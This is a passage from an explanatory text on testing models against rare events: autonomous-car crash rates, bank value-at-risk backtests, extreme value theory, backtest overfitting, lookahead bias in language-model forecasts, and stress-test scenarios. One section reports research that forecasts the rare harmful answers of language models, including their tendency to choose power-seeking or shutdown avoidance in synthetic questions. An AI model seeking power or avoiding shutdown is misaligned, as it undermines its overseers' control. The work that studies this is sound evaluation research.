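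Waymo's cars have driven almost the 275 million miles in the table, but their record includes at least one death. In September 2025 a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where another car struck the motorcyclist and drove off (Arizona Daily Star, *Data*). Waymo may not have been to blame, but the human rate also counts deaths regardless of fault. With one death, it takes about 435 million miles to show that the rate is no higher than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The upper bound from Waymo's record is about 1.7, so the record does not yet show that its cars match human drivers on deaths.

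The evidence on crashes is much stronger. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, compared Waymo with human drivers in the same four cities. It counted 64 crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police over about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Chance would rarely move a count of 64 below 48 or above 80, so a gap this large is very unlikely to be luck. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where there was little data (Carrier Management, 2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles, which found 55% fewer police-reported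 crashes and 80% fewer crashes with reported injuries.

Waymo claims 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, a reduction of 55, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock thought that only crash rates might be practical to establish by driving. A much larger fleet, and an improvement far greater than the 20% they considered, have probably made it practical to establish injury rates too.

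These miles still cover only certain conditions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo did no driverless freeway driving during the institute's study, although freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. The cars also often drive empty, so they can injure fewer people. In May 2026, after its cars had driven more than 200 million miles, Waymo paused its freeway service to fix how they handled construction sites. A clean record on city streets is little evidence of how the cars will handle roadworks on a freeway.

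### A bank's value-at-risk model

A bank can test its market-risk model by counting failures that should occur at a set rate. A 99% one-day value-at-risk is the loss that, according to the model, the bank's portfolio will exceed on only 1% of days. If the value-at-risk is £10 million and the bank loses £12 million, that day is an exceedance. A correct model should average 2.5 exceedances in a year of 250 trading days. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, designed a backtest that a model passes if it has four or fewer exceedances in that period. A bank whose model has five or more may have to hold extra capital.

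Suppose the model understates the risk and losses actually exceed its figure on 2% of days. The average is then five exceedances a year. The chance of exactly k exceedances is

C(250, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days from 250. For k from 0 to 4, the chances are 0.6%, 3.3%, 8.3%, 14.0% and 17.7%, which add up to about 44%. A model with double the permitted failure rate therefore passes nearly half the time.

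Lowering the limit to three exceedances would cut the bad model's chance of passing to 26%, but a correct model would then fail 24% of the time, up from 11%. More data reduces both errors. Over 1,000 days, a limit of 14 exceedances passes the bad model about 10% of the time and fails a correct one about 8% of the time. However, 1,000 trading days are four years, during which the bank may have changed its portfolio and its model. All these figures also assume that days are independent. Turbulent days tend to follow one another, so a quiet year is weaker evidence than the calculation implies.

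The test also doesn't account for the size of each loss. Losses of £11 million and £300 million would each count as one exceedance, although the second might ruin the bank.

### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a dataset. Analysts use it to estimate losses larger than any on record. They choose a high threshold u, keep only the losses above it and fit a curve to the amounts by which those losses exceed u. For a wide range of distributions, these excesses approximately follow the generalised Pareto distribution if the threshold is high enough. The chance that a loss X exceeds x, given that it exceeds u, is then

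P(X > x | X > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess. The shape ξ determines how quickly larger losses become rarer, and a higher value makes very large losses more likely. If losses exceed the threshold on a share q of days, the loss that they exceed with probability p on any given day is

x = u + (σ/ξ) × [(q/p)^ξ − 1]

Suppose a fund loses more than 2% on 5% of days, and the scale is 1%. To find the loss it should exceed once in 10,000 days, or about 40 years of trading, we use q/p = 0.05 ÷ 0.0001 = 500. With a shape of 0.2, 500^0.2 is 3.47, so the loss is 2% + 5% × 2.47, or about 14%. With a shape of 0.4, 500^0.4 is 12.0, so the loss is 2% + 2.5% × 11.0, or about 30%. As the shape approaches zero, the loss falls to about 8%.

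The fund could easily confuse these shapes. The standard error of the estimated shape is roughly (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of losses above the threshold. Four years of data contain about 50 such losses. If the estimate is 0.2, its standard error is 0.17, so a true shape of 0.4 is well within the plausible range. With twenty years of data the standard error falls to about 0.08, but the older losses come from a different market. Lowering the threshold would also provide more losses, but it would include ordinary ones that may not follow the formula. A fund that reports a single figure of 14% therefore hides most of its uncertainty.

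The method assumes that all the losses come from one unchanging distribution, and that they are independent or the analyst has allowed for clusters. It can estimate larger losses of a kind the fund has already had, but it cannot allow for a cause that has not yet produced a loss. Suppose that each day there is a 1 in 5,000 chance that the fund's only clearing bank fails, which would cost the fund 40% of its value. The loss to expect once in 10,000 days is then at least 40%. But there is an 82% chance that 1,000 days of data contain no such failure, in which case the analyst would still estimate 14% or 30%.

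### Forecasts of rare language-model behaviour

Developers of language models have much the same problem on a larger scale. They may test a model on a thousand queries before releasing it to people who send it billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used extreme value theory to forecast from a small test how likely harmful answers would become over many more queries. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they tested.

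Jones and colleagues replaced pass-or-fail results with probabilities. A model's answer can vary between attempts, so a query it usually refuses may still have, say, a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer. They measured this probability, p, for each test query and converted it to a score, −ln(−ln p). They then plotted the logarithm of the share of queries above each score and fitted a straight line through the ten highest scores. A straight line on this plot corresponds to a generalised Pareto tail with a shape parameter of zero.

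For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 0.01% chance of a harmful answer and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. The value of −ln p then falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. The straight line implies that it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is about 0.6% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 2% for the riskiest in 100,000. The overall risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

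To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time, and an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The average error of Jones's method was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more. Most of these errors concerned tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

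To save computing time, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, although a model can phrase a harmful answer in many ways. In a smaller experiment that sampled full answers, the forecasts correctly predicted in 75% of cases when the highest probability would exceed 50%. The researchers also varied the standing instructions that developers give a model and forecast how likely it would be to choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell-curve method. These were synthetic multiple-choice questions, and a model may behave differently when it writes freely or takes actions.

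A lender could use the same basic idea by recording how close each day came to a limit instead of only counting breaches. If it stops lending when daily approvals reach 500, a year when they peaked at 480 is much more worrying than a year when they peaked at 210, though neither year had a breach.

Each forecast line is fitted to only ten scores, so one unusual query can change the result considerably. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most a thousand times as many queries as in the test, but a forecast from a thousand queries to a billion covers a million times as many. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source. After release, people who want to misuse a model change their queries as they learn what works, and other users find new applications, so the most dangerous queries may be of a kind missing from the test.

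## Checking whether a backtest can be trusted

A backtest can add years of results to a model's short track record in an afternoon, but developers can easily get a good result by accident. Before relying on one, a reviewer should find out how many versions of the model the developers tried, which cases have no recorded outcome, and whether the model's training data contained the answers.

### The best of many trials

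Investors often judge a trading strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average annual return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. A strategy that beats cash by 10% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 1.

A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio over T years varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√T. If a firm tests 1,000 independent worthless strategies, the highest measured ratio will on average be 3.24 standard deviations above zero. That is a Sharpe ratio of about 3.2 on one year of data, or about 1.4 on five years.

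| Worthless strategies tried | Best ratio, one year | Best ratio, five years | Best ratio, twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

A lender can make the same mistake. If its developers try 1,000 combinations of inputs and approval cut-offs and keep the one that would have earned the most on the 2018 applicants, part of that combination's profit is luck. Its backtest doesn't show how many others they tried, so the reviewer needs the development log. A missing log is a bad sign, and so is a profit that vanishes when the cut-off moves from 5% to 5.2%. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, by Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, criticizes analysts for rarely reporting how many versions they tried. It adds that in markets with memory, where past price moves influence later ones, an overfitted strategy should be expected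 to lose money, not just break even.

Held-out data gives less protection than it seems to. If 1,000 worthless strategies each have a 5% chance of passing the held-out test, about 50 will pass. Developers who retest on the same held-out data after every failure also gradually fit their model to it.

The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado (2014) introduced in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, compares the winner with the best result that luck would produce. Let S be the winner's measured ratio and S₀ the table's figure for that number of trials and years. If returns are roughly normal, the deflated ratio is about

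Φ((S − S₀) × √T)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose the best of 1,000 strategies has a ratio of 2.0 over five years. Then S₀ is 1.45 and the result is Φ(1.23), or 89%, which is short of the usual 95%. If the developers had tried only one strategy, S₀ would be zero and the result would be above 99.99%. The full formula also penalises strategies that make many small gains and an occasional huge loss, though only if the data include such a loss. Harvey and Liu (2013), in *Backtesting*, propose a similar "haircut" for reported Sharpe ratios.

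The number of independent trials is uncertain. A thousand slight variations on one rule amount to far fewer than a thousand independent trials, so correcting for all of them may be too harsh. The correction may also be too lenient, because a log of trials leaves out ideas that the developers borrowed from people who had already tested them on the same data.

*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2017) evaluates how the developers chose the winning strategy. The analyst divides the record into, say, 16 equal blocks, which gives 12,870 ways to choose eight of them. For each choice, the analyst finds the strategy that did best on those eight blocks and checks its rank on the other eight. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of choices in which that strategy ranks in the bottom half. It is around 50% for worthless strategies, and the teaching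 text *Backtesting and Validation* recommends rejecting anything above 5%.

This calculation needs the results of every strategy, including the discarded ones. It can unfairly penalize a set of equally good strategies because their ranking is mostly chance. Like any test on past records, it cannot show that a strategy would survive a new kind of crisis.

### Missing outcomes

A lender finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Suppose a new model would have approved 10,000 past applicants, of whom the lender accepted 8,000 and rejected 2,000. Of the 8,000, 320 defaulted, so the default rate is 4% in a backtest that leaves out the other 2,000. The lender breaks even at 10%, or 1,000 defaults. The new model would therefore lose money only if more than 680 of the 2,000 rejected applicants, or 34%, had defaulted, which is fairly reassuring. If the lender had rejected 6,000 of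 the 10,000 and 4% of the rest had defaulted, the limit would be 14%, which is much less reassuring. A reviewer can do this calculation in minutes, and should worry about any backtest that omits the number of approvals with no known outcome.

Lenders often try to fill the gap with reject inference, estimating whether rejected applicants would have repaid. One method gives extra weight to accepted borrowers who resemble the rejected ones. It assumes that the lender's past decisions depended only on the recorded data, and that every type of applicant had some chance of acceptance. If loan officers rejected people for seeming evasive in an interview, accepted borrowers with the same income and job will be safer than the rejected applicants they represent.

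Another method predicts the missing outcomes and adds them to the training data. The version in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) uses a simple model to score the rejected applicants, keeps only those with the highest and lowest scores, and adds more predicted defaulters than predicted repayers. A different type of model then makes the lending decisions, which reduces the risk of amplifying the first model's errors. But the added outcomes still come from a model trained on accepted borrowers, so their accuracy depends on the same pattern holding for rejected applicants.

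The most reliable remedy is to lend to a random sample of applicants whom the model would reject. If the lender makes 500 such loans and 20% default, it earns £150,000 and loses £300,000, a net cost of £150,000. It then knows the default rate of this group to within about 3.5 percentage points. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes a sample with real outcomes for both accepted and rejected applicants as the decisive test of any reject-inference method. It also notes that evidence for these methods is scarce, and that several studies used data only on accepted applicants.

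Survivorship bias is a similar fault, in which a database drops firms that failed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 listed companies go bankrupt and their shares become worthless, while the other 900 gain 10%. A backtest on the surviving companies shows a gain of 10%, but an investor who put equal amounts into all 1,000 would have lost 1%. The bias is likely if almost no company disappears from the database. The remedy is to rebuild the list as it stood on each past date and include each failed company's final losses. If the final price is missing, the reviewer can set it to zero and see whether the strategy still makes money.

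Agencies revise economic statistics for years, so a backtest for 2008 should use the growth figures available in 2008. A reviewer can choose ten past decisions at random and check that every input was available on the date of the decision, with the value the backtest used.

### Language models that have memorised the past

Even if every input has the right date, the model itself may contain information from after the test period. Some firms now use large language models to judge news headlines or forecast the economy. Text from 2023 includes many accounts of the 2008 crash, so a model trained on it may produce a good forecast for 2008 from memory.

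In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for past economic figures, giving it only the name of the statistic and the date. The OpenAI model's training data end in October 2023. For dates from 1990 to September 2023, its answers were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for the American unemployment rate and 0.15 for economic growth. For dates after the cutoff, the errors rose to 0.26 and 0.95 points.

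Instructing the model to ignore later events did not help. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing after 2010, it correctly classified growth as above or below 2.5% in 97.6% of quarters before that date and 98.0% after it. Accuracy was 40% after its actual training cutoff, but that period ran only to February 2025 and contains about five quarters, so 40% may mean two correct answers out of five.

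Memorised outcomes also affect forecasts from news. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B a company's name and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day, with "unknown" as a third option. For 29 July 2020, when Kodak's shares jumped after news of a government loan, the model gave a probability of about 99.99% for a rise without seeing any news. Its tendency to give a definite answer fell almost to zero for dates after its December 2023 cutoff.

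Gao and colleagues then had the model forecast next-day returns from headlines. Before the cutoff, a verdict one step more positive was associated with a return 0.21 percentage points higher. When the model's tendency to answer the date-only question was one standard deviation higher, that effect was 0.067 points larger, or about a third. This difference disappeared in 2024, after the cutoff. A reviewer can run the same test on any model that outputs the probabilities of its answers.

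Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, tested three open models at 80 dates from 2005 to 2025. They gave each model the current interest rate, growth and inflation, and asked for a forecast one year ahead. They then repeated the request with the same figures but changed the date to February 2030. They drew 100 forecasts for each version and told the models to ignore all information from three years before the real date onwards. A model that followed this instruction should have given the same forecasts for both dates, but none of the three models did.

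The gaps were largest around the 2007–09 crisis and the 2020 pandemic, the periods that matter most for stress testing. Part of the gap is harmless, because a forecaster in November 2008 would already have known that banks were in trouble. But one model's forecast dated August 2008 cited a sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

Two other experiments measured how much such knowledge improves results. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small language models, each on text up to a different year from 2013 to 2024, and used them to trade on 61,290 company headlines. Using the previous year's model for each year's headlines gave a Sharpe ratio of 3.20. Using the 2024 model for all of them gave 3.65. The luckiest of 1,000 worthless strategies would reach only about 1.0 over those eleven years, so picking the best of many strategies is unlikely to explain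 the 3.20.

*Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) found no clear benefit when models read Federal Reserve documents to help estimate economic growth. With models that might have memorised the outcomes, the change in error ranged from a 0.9% increase to a 3.4% decrease. However, with only 50 quarters of data, the test could reliably detect only improvements of 8.8% to 13.1%. The results are therefore compatible with those for headlines, which came from more than a thousand times as many cases.

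Arunkumar and colleagues also show that a memory test needs a higher baseline than chance. They gave models only a date and asked whether growth in that quarter exceeded 2%. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, but models that could not have known most of the answers reached as high as 0.64, apparently because of general associations with dates and eras. Seven modern models scored between 0.66 and 0.83, so the lowest was only 0.02 above this higher baseline.

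### Removing the memory

Masking replaces names, dates and figures with neutral labels, but it works poorly for well-known companies. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the opening statement of an earnings call by Ethan Allen, an American furniture company, and GPT-4o still identified the company, the quarter and the year. It also identified the company in every masked call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Crises are probably just as hard to disguise, since a month in which 20 million Americans lost their jobs can only be April 2020. Removing enough detail to hide the month would also remove much of the information the model is supposed to respond to.

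Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, instead reduce the influence of memorised outcomes while the model is running. They tested five models on the shares of five very large companies. For the model most affected, the correction cut the average backtest return by 67.1%. The three larger models' results hardly changed for 2025, a year the models could not have memorised. This suggests that the method removed memory more than skill. Lopez-Lira and colleagues object that when a model is trained to forget, nobody can tell from outside whether the information has gone or the model has just stopped showing it. Their objection also seems to apply to this method.

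Training a model only on text up to a date avoids this problem. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) introduced ChronoGPT, a series of models built by adding one year of text at a time. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) reports that the version ending in 1999 failed to name the correct winner in any of five later presidential elections. However, it answered "Obama" for 2020, which is odd given its cutoff. The question's wording may have prompted the name, or later text may have been included in the training data. The paper acknowledges that errors in recorded publication dates are possible.

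These models are also weak. The largest in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) has 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training, and performs almost as well as ordinary models with 4 to 7 billion. Eliseev and Seleznev describe such models as several orders of magnitude smaller than modern ones. If a firm that uses a leading commercial model ran its backtest on one of these, it would be testing a different and much less capable system.

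### Clean periods without a crisis

Testing the actual model on events after its training cutoff gives the cleanest evidence. Developers' stated cutoffs can be unreliable, so Eliseev and Seleznev recommend using the model's release date instead. It is safest to record forecasts before the outcomes exist. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this by evaluating forecasts of economic indicators in real time.

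This period is usually too short to include the start of a crisis. Suppose a crisis begins in one year out of ten. If a firm replaces its model two years after the cutoff, the chance that the clean period includes the start of a crisis is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If it replaces the model after one year, the chance is 10%. The 1999 version of ChronoGPT has a clean period that includes both 2008 and 2020, but few firms would want to use it. A reviewer can therefore rarely run a clean test of the firm's own model in a crisis, and usually has to choose between testing that model in calm conditions and testing a much weaker one in a crisis.

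The recent period seems best for judging ordinary accuracy, and the dated models for checking whether the general approach, such as basing lending decisions on news, would have worked in 2008. A good result from the firm's own model on 2008 deserves almost no weight. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that a bad result is equally uninformative about forecasting skill, because the model may be imitating what people believed at the time. A lender should still investigate if its model approves ruinous loans in a replay of 2008, whatever the reason.

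Firms can also prepare for the next crisis by keeping retired models running in the background and recording each decision with its date. A model that a lender retired in 2024 would then have a clean period that grows every year, although its results would apply to the current model only to the extent that the two behave alike.

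## Writing scenarios for events without precedent

A backtest can cover only crises that have happened, so testing a decision model against any other kind requires someone to write a scenario. Besides replaying a past crisis, the tester can alter one, invent a new one, or start from a failure and work back to conditions that would cause it.

### Choosing a scenario

A replay uses the recorded values from a real crisis, such as monthly unemployment, house prices and interest rates from 2007 to 2009. The values are consistent with each other because they occurred together, and nobody in the firm can dismiss them as far-fetched. But many inputs have no records from past crises, so a lender that launched its phone app in 2019, for example, has to invent app data for 2008.

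Replaying a past crisis also replays the authorities' response to it. The consultancy iason (2025), summarising a text by the European Central Bank, warns that banks' models often underestimate risk because they rely on historical data, especially when government spending softened recent shocks. A lender that replays 2020 will see unemployment rise sharply while few borrowers default, and may wrongly conclude that unemployment has little effect on defaults.

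Altering a past crisis can correct for this. The tester could keep the closures of 2020 and remove the support payments, which is probably the most useful change a lender can make. The tester could also change the place, as an analyst in 2006 could have done by applying the local housing busts in Los Angeles and Toronto to the whole United States. Making a crisis bigger is riskier. If interest rates fell by 5 percentage points in the original and now stand at 3%, a crisis twice the size would take them to −7%. An altered crisis also spreads in much the same way as the original, so it is unlikely to expose a weakness that the original didn't affect.

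An invented scenario can expose weaknesses in a model, but its loss figures are guesses. Hughes's example is a cyberattack that brings down computer networks worldwide. He accepts that it would add risk to the financial system, but thinks it almost impossible to work out how much. Testing a model against such a scenario can still show which of its inputs would freeze, disappear or become misleading. The main limit is imagination, since people tend to write scenarios about whatever worries them at the time.

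Gil recommends that testers look at many combinations of shocks, select some that are severe but plausible, and only then write a narrative around them. This should turn up combinations that nobody would have thought to write a story about. However, the method uses past data to estimate how variables move together, so it can still miss a relationship that has never occurred.

For a reverse stress test, take the earlier lender with 80% office workers, 20% restaurant workers and a break-even default rate of 10%. If office workers default at their usual 3%, the default rate r among restaurant workers that brings the lender to this point is

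0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × r = 10%

so r = 38%. If the office workers' rate doubles to 6%, r falls to 26%. Many combinations cause the same failure, and the tester looks for the most believable ones. The advantage is that nobody has to guess how bad the crisis will be. The staff only have to judge whether anything could make 38% of restaurant workers default, and a government order closing restaurants is an obvious candidate.

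The method can fail if the tester calculates the damage with a model that doesn't respond to extreme conditions. The decision tree described earlier never predicts a default rate above 5%, however high unemployment goes, so a careless tester might conclude that the lender is safe.

### Turning a story into inputs

Suppose a supermarket's model orders fresh bread each day by averaging the last seven days' sales. A tester wants to know how well the model would work if card payments failed nationwide.

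1. Pick the shock, and state when it starts and ends. Every card terminal in the country stops working on a Monday morning and starts again on Saturday.
2. Trace its channels until they reach something the model reads. Shoppers without cash buy less, so recorded sales fall.
3. Set values. The shop normally sells 1,000 loaves a day, 70% of them to customers who pay by card. If one in seven of those customers finds some cash, sales fall to 300 + 100 = 400 loaves for each of the five days. On Saturday demand returns to 1,000.
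4. Check that the values fit together. If cash machines fail too, 400 is too high for the later days. The shop also cannot sell more loaves than it has.
5. Add the variables that the model does not use. Here these include whether the card network is working and how many customers leave without bread.

On Saturday the model averages two normal days and five bad ones, and orders 571 loaves. The shop sells all of them and could have sold 429 more, but it records only 571 sales. The model therefore orders 510 loaves on Sunday and 440 on Monday. Its orders eventually settle at about 460 a day and never recover, because the shop cannot sell bread it did not order.

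A scenario that ended on Friday, or one that set values only for recorded sales, would have missed this. Real ordering systems usually hold some spare stock, and many correct for empty shelves, so the tester would need to check whether this one does.

A shock affects bread sales within hours but takes much longer to affect loans. An ECB analysis found that companies' risk of default can peak about a year after an oil supply disruption, according to *Stress tests 2027* in the Greek newspaper Proto Thema. The European Union's next bank stress test will cover 2027 to 2029, which is long enough to include such a delay. Angeloni and Claessens note in *Slow-Burning Risks* that three years is the usual length, and argue that supervisors should pay more attention to threats that build up over longer periods.

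### Measuring how unusual a scenario is

Each value in a scenario may look reasonable when the combination is very strange. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a combination lies from the historical average, allowing for the way the variables usually move together:

d = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of scenario values and μ the list of historical averages. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table that holds the variance of each variable and the covariance of each pair. For a single variable, d is just the number of standard deviations from the average. For two variables that lie a and b standard deviations from their averages and have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

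d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²)/(1 − ρ²)

Suppose yearly changes in unemployment and house prices have a correlation of −0.7, because house prices usually fall when unemployment rises. The table compares two scenarios and shows what their distances would be if the correlation were zero.

| Unemployment | House prices | Distance, correlation −0.7 | Distance, correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations up | 3 standard deviations down | 3.3 | 4.2 |
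| 3 standard deviations up | 1 standard deviation up | 5.3 | 3.2 |

Given the historical correlation, the scenario with the milder change in house prices is much more unusual. If the changes followed a normal distribution, the chance of a combination at least as unusual would be e^(−d²/2), where d is the Mahalanobis distance from the mean. This chance is about 1 year in 200 for the ordinary slump, but 1 year in 1.1 million for the slump with rising house prices. Yet in 2020 American unemployment soared and house prices rose.

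The distance depends on historical correlations because Σ comes from historical data. A tester who used it to reject implausible scenarios would have rejected the one that looked more like 2020. The distance also can't be computed for a variable that never changed in the record. If governments never closed restaurants in the years covered by the data, the variance in weeks of closure is zero and the formula divides by zero.

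When the distance is large, it is still useful to look for a reason. The combination should stay in the test if the tester can explain it, for example if support payments and low interest rates are holding up house prices. If nobody can explain it, someone may have entered a value with the wrong sign.

### What bank supervisors do

Bank supervisors have more experience writing scenarios than almost anyone else. They measure severity mainly by the common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio, which is a bank's best-quality capital as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets.

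The Federal Reserve writes a new scenario each year for the largest American banks. It bases the scenario on American recessions since the Second World War, according to *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models*. It first sets a path for unemployment, then chooses broadly consistent paths for other measures of economic activity. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment rose by 5.9 percentage points to 10%, house prices fell by about 33% and commercial property prices by about 30%. Banks with large trading businesses also face a sudden shock to market prices and the default of their largest counterparty.

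The result affects how much capital a bank must hold. The Federal Reserve adds a year of planned dividends to the fall in the bank's CET1 ratio from its starting point to its lowest point. If the ratio falls from 13% to 10% and the bank plans dividends worth 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets, it needs a buffer of 3.5 percentage points above the minimum.

Starting with unemployment keeps the scenario consistent but ties the other variables to historical correlations. In 2019 the Federal Reserve decided to allow a smaller rise in unemployment in tests held during a downturn, and noted that this would make other variables less severe too.

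The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) describes a very different kind of recession, which the Bank used in its 2025 stress test. A severe shock to global supply causes a deep recession and higher inflation, and central banks raise interest rates. The banks' combined CET1 ratio falls from 14.5% to 11.0% in the first year, and no bank had to strengthen its capital. In a typical American recession, by contrast, inflation and interest rates fall. A mortgage model could easily pass a test with falling rates and fail one with rising rates, because borrowers' monthly payments would go up just as some of them lost their jobs. A lender should therefore test its model against both kinds of recession.

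The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) had 110 banks write their own scenarios. Each bank had to find a geopolitical event that would reduce its CET1 ratio by at least 3 percentage points, and about a fifth chose a larger fall. The ECB based the target on crises of the last 15 to 20 years, in which the median fall among national banking sectors that lost capital in a given year was about 2.25 to 2.5 points. The minimum loss therefore came from history, even though the banks could invent the event. The ECB warns against comparing the 3 points with the results of its regular tests. The 3.5-point fall in the British test is not comparable either, because it is a result rather than a target.

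Banks had to consider three channels: financial markets, the real economy, and safety and security, which includes physical damage and cyberattacks. They could assume that central banks would change interest rates, but not that governments would provide support they had not already approved. The banks' scenarios included wars, sanctions, political instability and interruptions to energy supplies. About a quarter named a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review, May 2026* (2026) calls the outbreak of war there unexpected and reports disruption to shipping through the strait. A bank deserves credit for foresight only if it wrote its scenario before the war began.

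The exercise also exposed faults that a single scenario from a supervisor would have revealed less clearly. Some banks needed far larger shocks than others to reach the target. The ECB notes that such a bank may have a low risk profile, but its models may also respond too little to the scenario. In some cases the story had no clear connection with the loans most exposed to it. Some banks assumed they would keep expanding during the crisis. Many banks planned similar rescue measures, which may work less well if every bank takes them at once.

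Most of these faults have equivalents in a decision model. A tester can check whether the scenario reaches the model's riskiest decisions and assumes a realistic volume of business. Testers can also easily copy the ban on new government support, which keeps them from treating 2020 as proof that unemployment is harmless.

### Publishing the test in advance

The Federal Reserve has proposed to publish full documentation of its models every year and to invite public comment on any material changes. It would also publish each year's scenarios for comment before finalizing them. It set a deadline of 22 January 2026 for comments on the proposal and asked whether it should write the models into its regulations.

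The main objection to publishing the model is that banks will adjust their holdings to suit the test. Suppose the published model assumes that 6% of all office loans will be lost, whatever the condition of the building. A bank could sell its loans on full buildings and buy loans on half-empty ones that pay more interest. Its risk would rise, but its test result would not get worse. The Federal Reserve used to give this as a reason for withholding some details of its models. It also worried that banks would copy its models and so miss the same risks.

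The Federal Reserve replies that banks could plan better, and might lend more, if they understood how much capital each line of business requires. It intends the test to remain sensitive to risk. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes, which matters when one model affects the capital of a whole industry. These benefits are real, but they do not stop a bank from buying the loans on half-empty buildings. The Federal Reserve could correct the model once it noticed the shift, though the new process would give banks notice of any material correction.

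A firm that tests its own models can share its methods and past scenarios with its developers but keep the next few scenarios secret until the test. Once developers have adjusted a model to pass a scenario, that scenario is no better as a test than held-out data they have used too often.

### COVID-19 and the futility argument

COVID-19 supports Hughes's view that forecasts of unprecedented events are unreliable. Early in the pandemic, he wrongly expected that Western governments would never impose strict lockdowns and that the stock market would take years to recover. The pandemic had little effect on banks' results, but Hughes says that if he had predicted this just before it began, people would probably have rejected the idea as absurdly optimistic.

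The official scenarios were no better as forecasts. In February 2020 the Federal Reserve published one in which unemployment reached 10% in the third quarter of 2021, share prices halved and house prices fell by 28%. It included no pandemic or lockdown. Actual unemployment was nearly 15% by April 2020. Share prices fell by about a third and recovered within months, and house prices rose.

The banks nevertheless got through the pandemic without a general crisis. Gil gives part of the credit to years of regular stress tests that had nothing to do with pandemics. Capital absorbs a loss regardless of its cause, so a bank that holds enough to survive an imaginary housing crash can use the same capital in a pandemic. According to the Federal Reserve, banks in the American test have more than doubled their common equity ratios since 2009 and added over $1 trillion of common equity, though this includes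 the years after the pandemic. The tests account for only part of the increase, because regulators also introduced other capital requirements after the 2008 crisis, including an additional one for the largest banks.

Government support kept many losses from reaching the banks, so their survival does not show that their capital would have been enough without that support.

The best available evidence comes from a June 2020 exercise in which the Federal Reserve applied three versions of the pandemic recession to 34 banks, leaving out the effects of stimulus payments and expanded unemployment benefits. Projected loan losses ranged from $560 billion to $700 billion. The banks' combined CET1 ratio fell from 12.0% to 9.5% in the mildest version and to 7.7% in the harshest. Both ratios are well above the 4.5% minimum, although several banks came close to their minimum in the harsher versions. This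 suggests that most large American banks would have survived with much less support. But the estimates came from models built on earlier recessions, so Hughes's objection applies to them too.

A scenario can be useful even if it is a poor forecast. A supervisor can use an inaccurate one to set a buffer, as long as the buffer is large enough and works against many causes. Frank Elderson, an executive board member of the ECB, made a similar point about climate risks in October 2026. Bentzien, in *EZB/Elderson*, quotes him as saying that the answer to "unknown unknowns" is to build resilience to surprises, as well as to use scenarios and models. His examples of resilience include spare capital, ready cash, operational capacity and the flexibility to change strategy.

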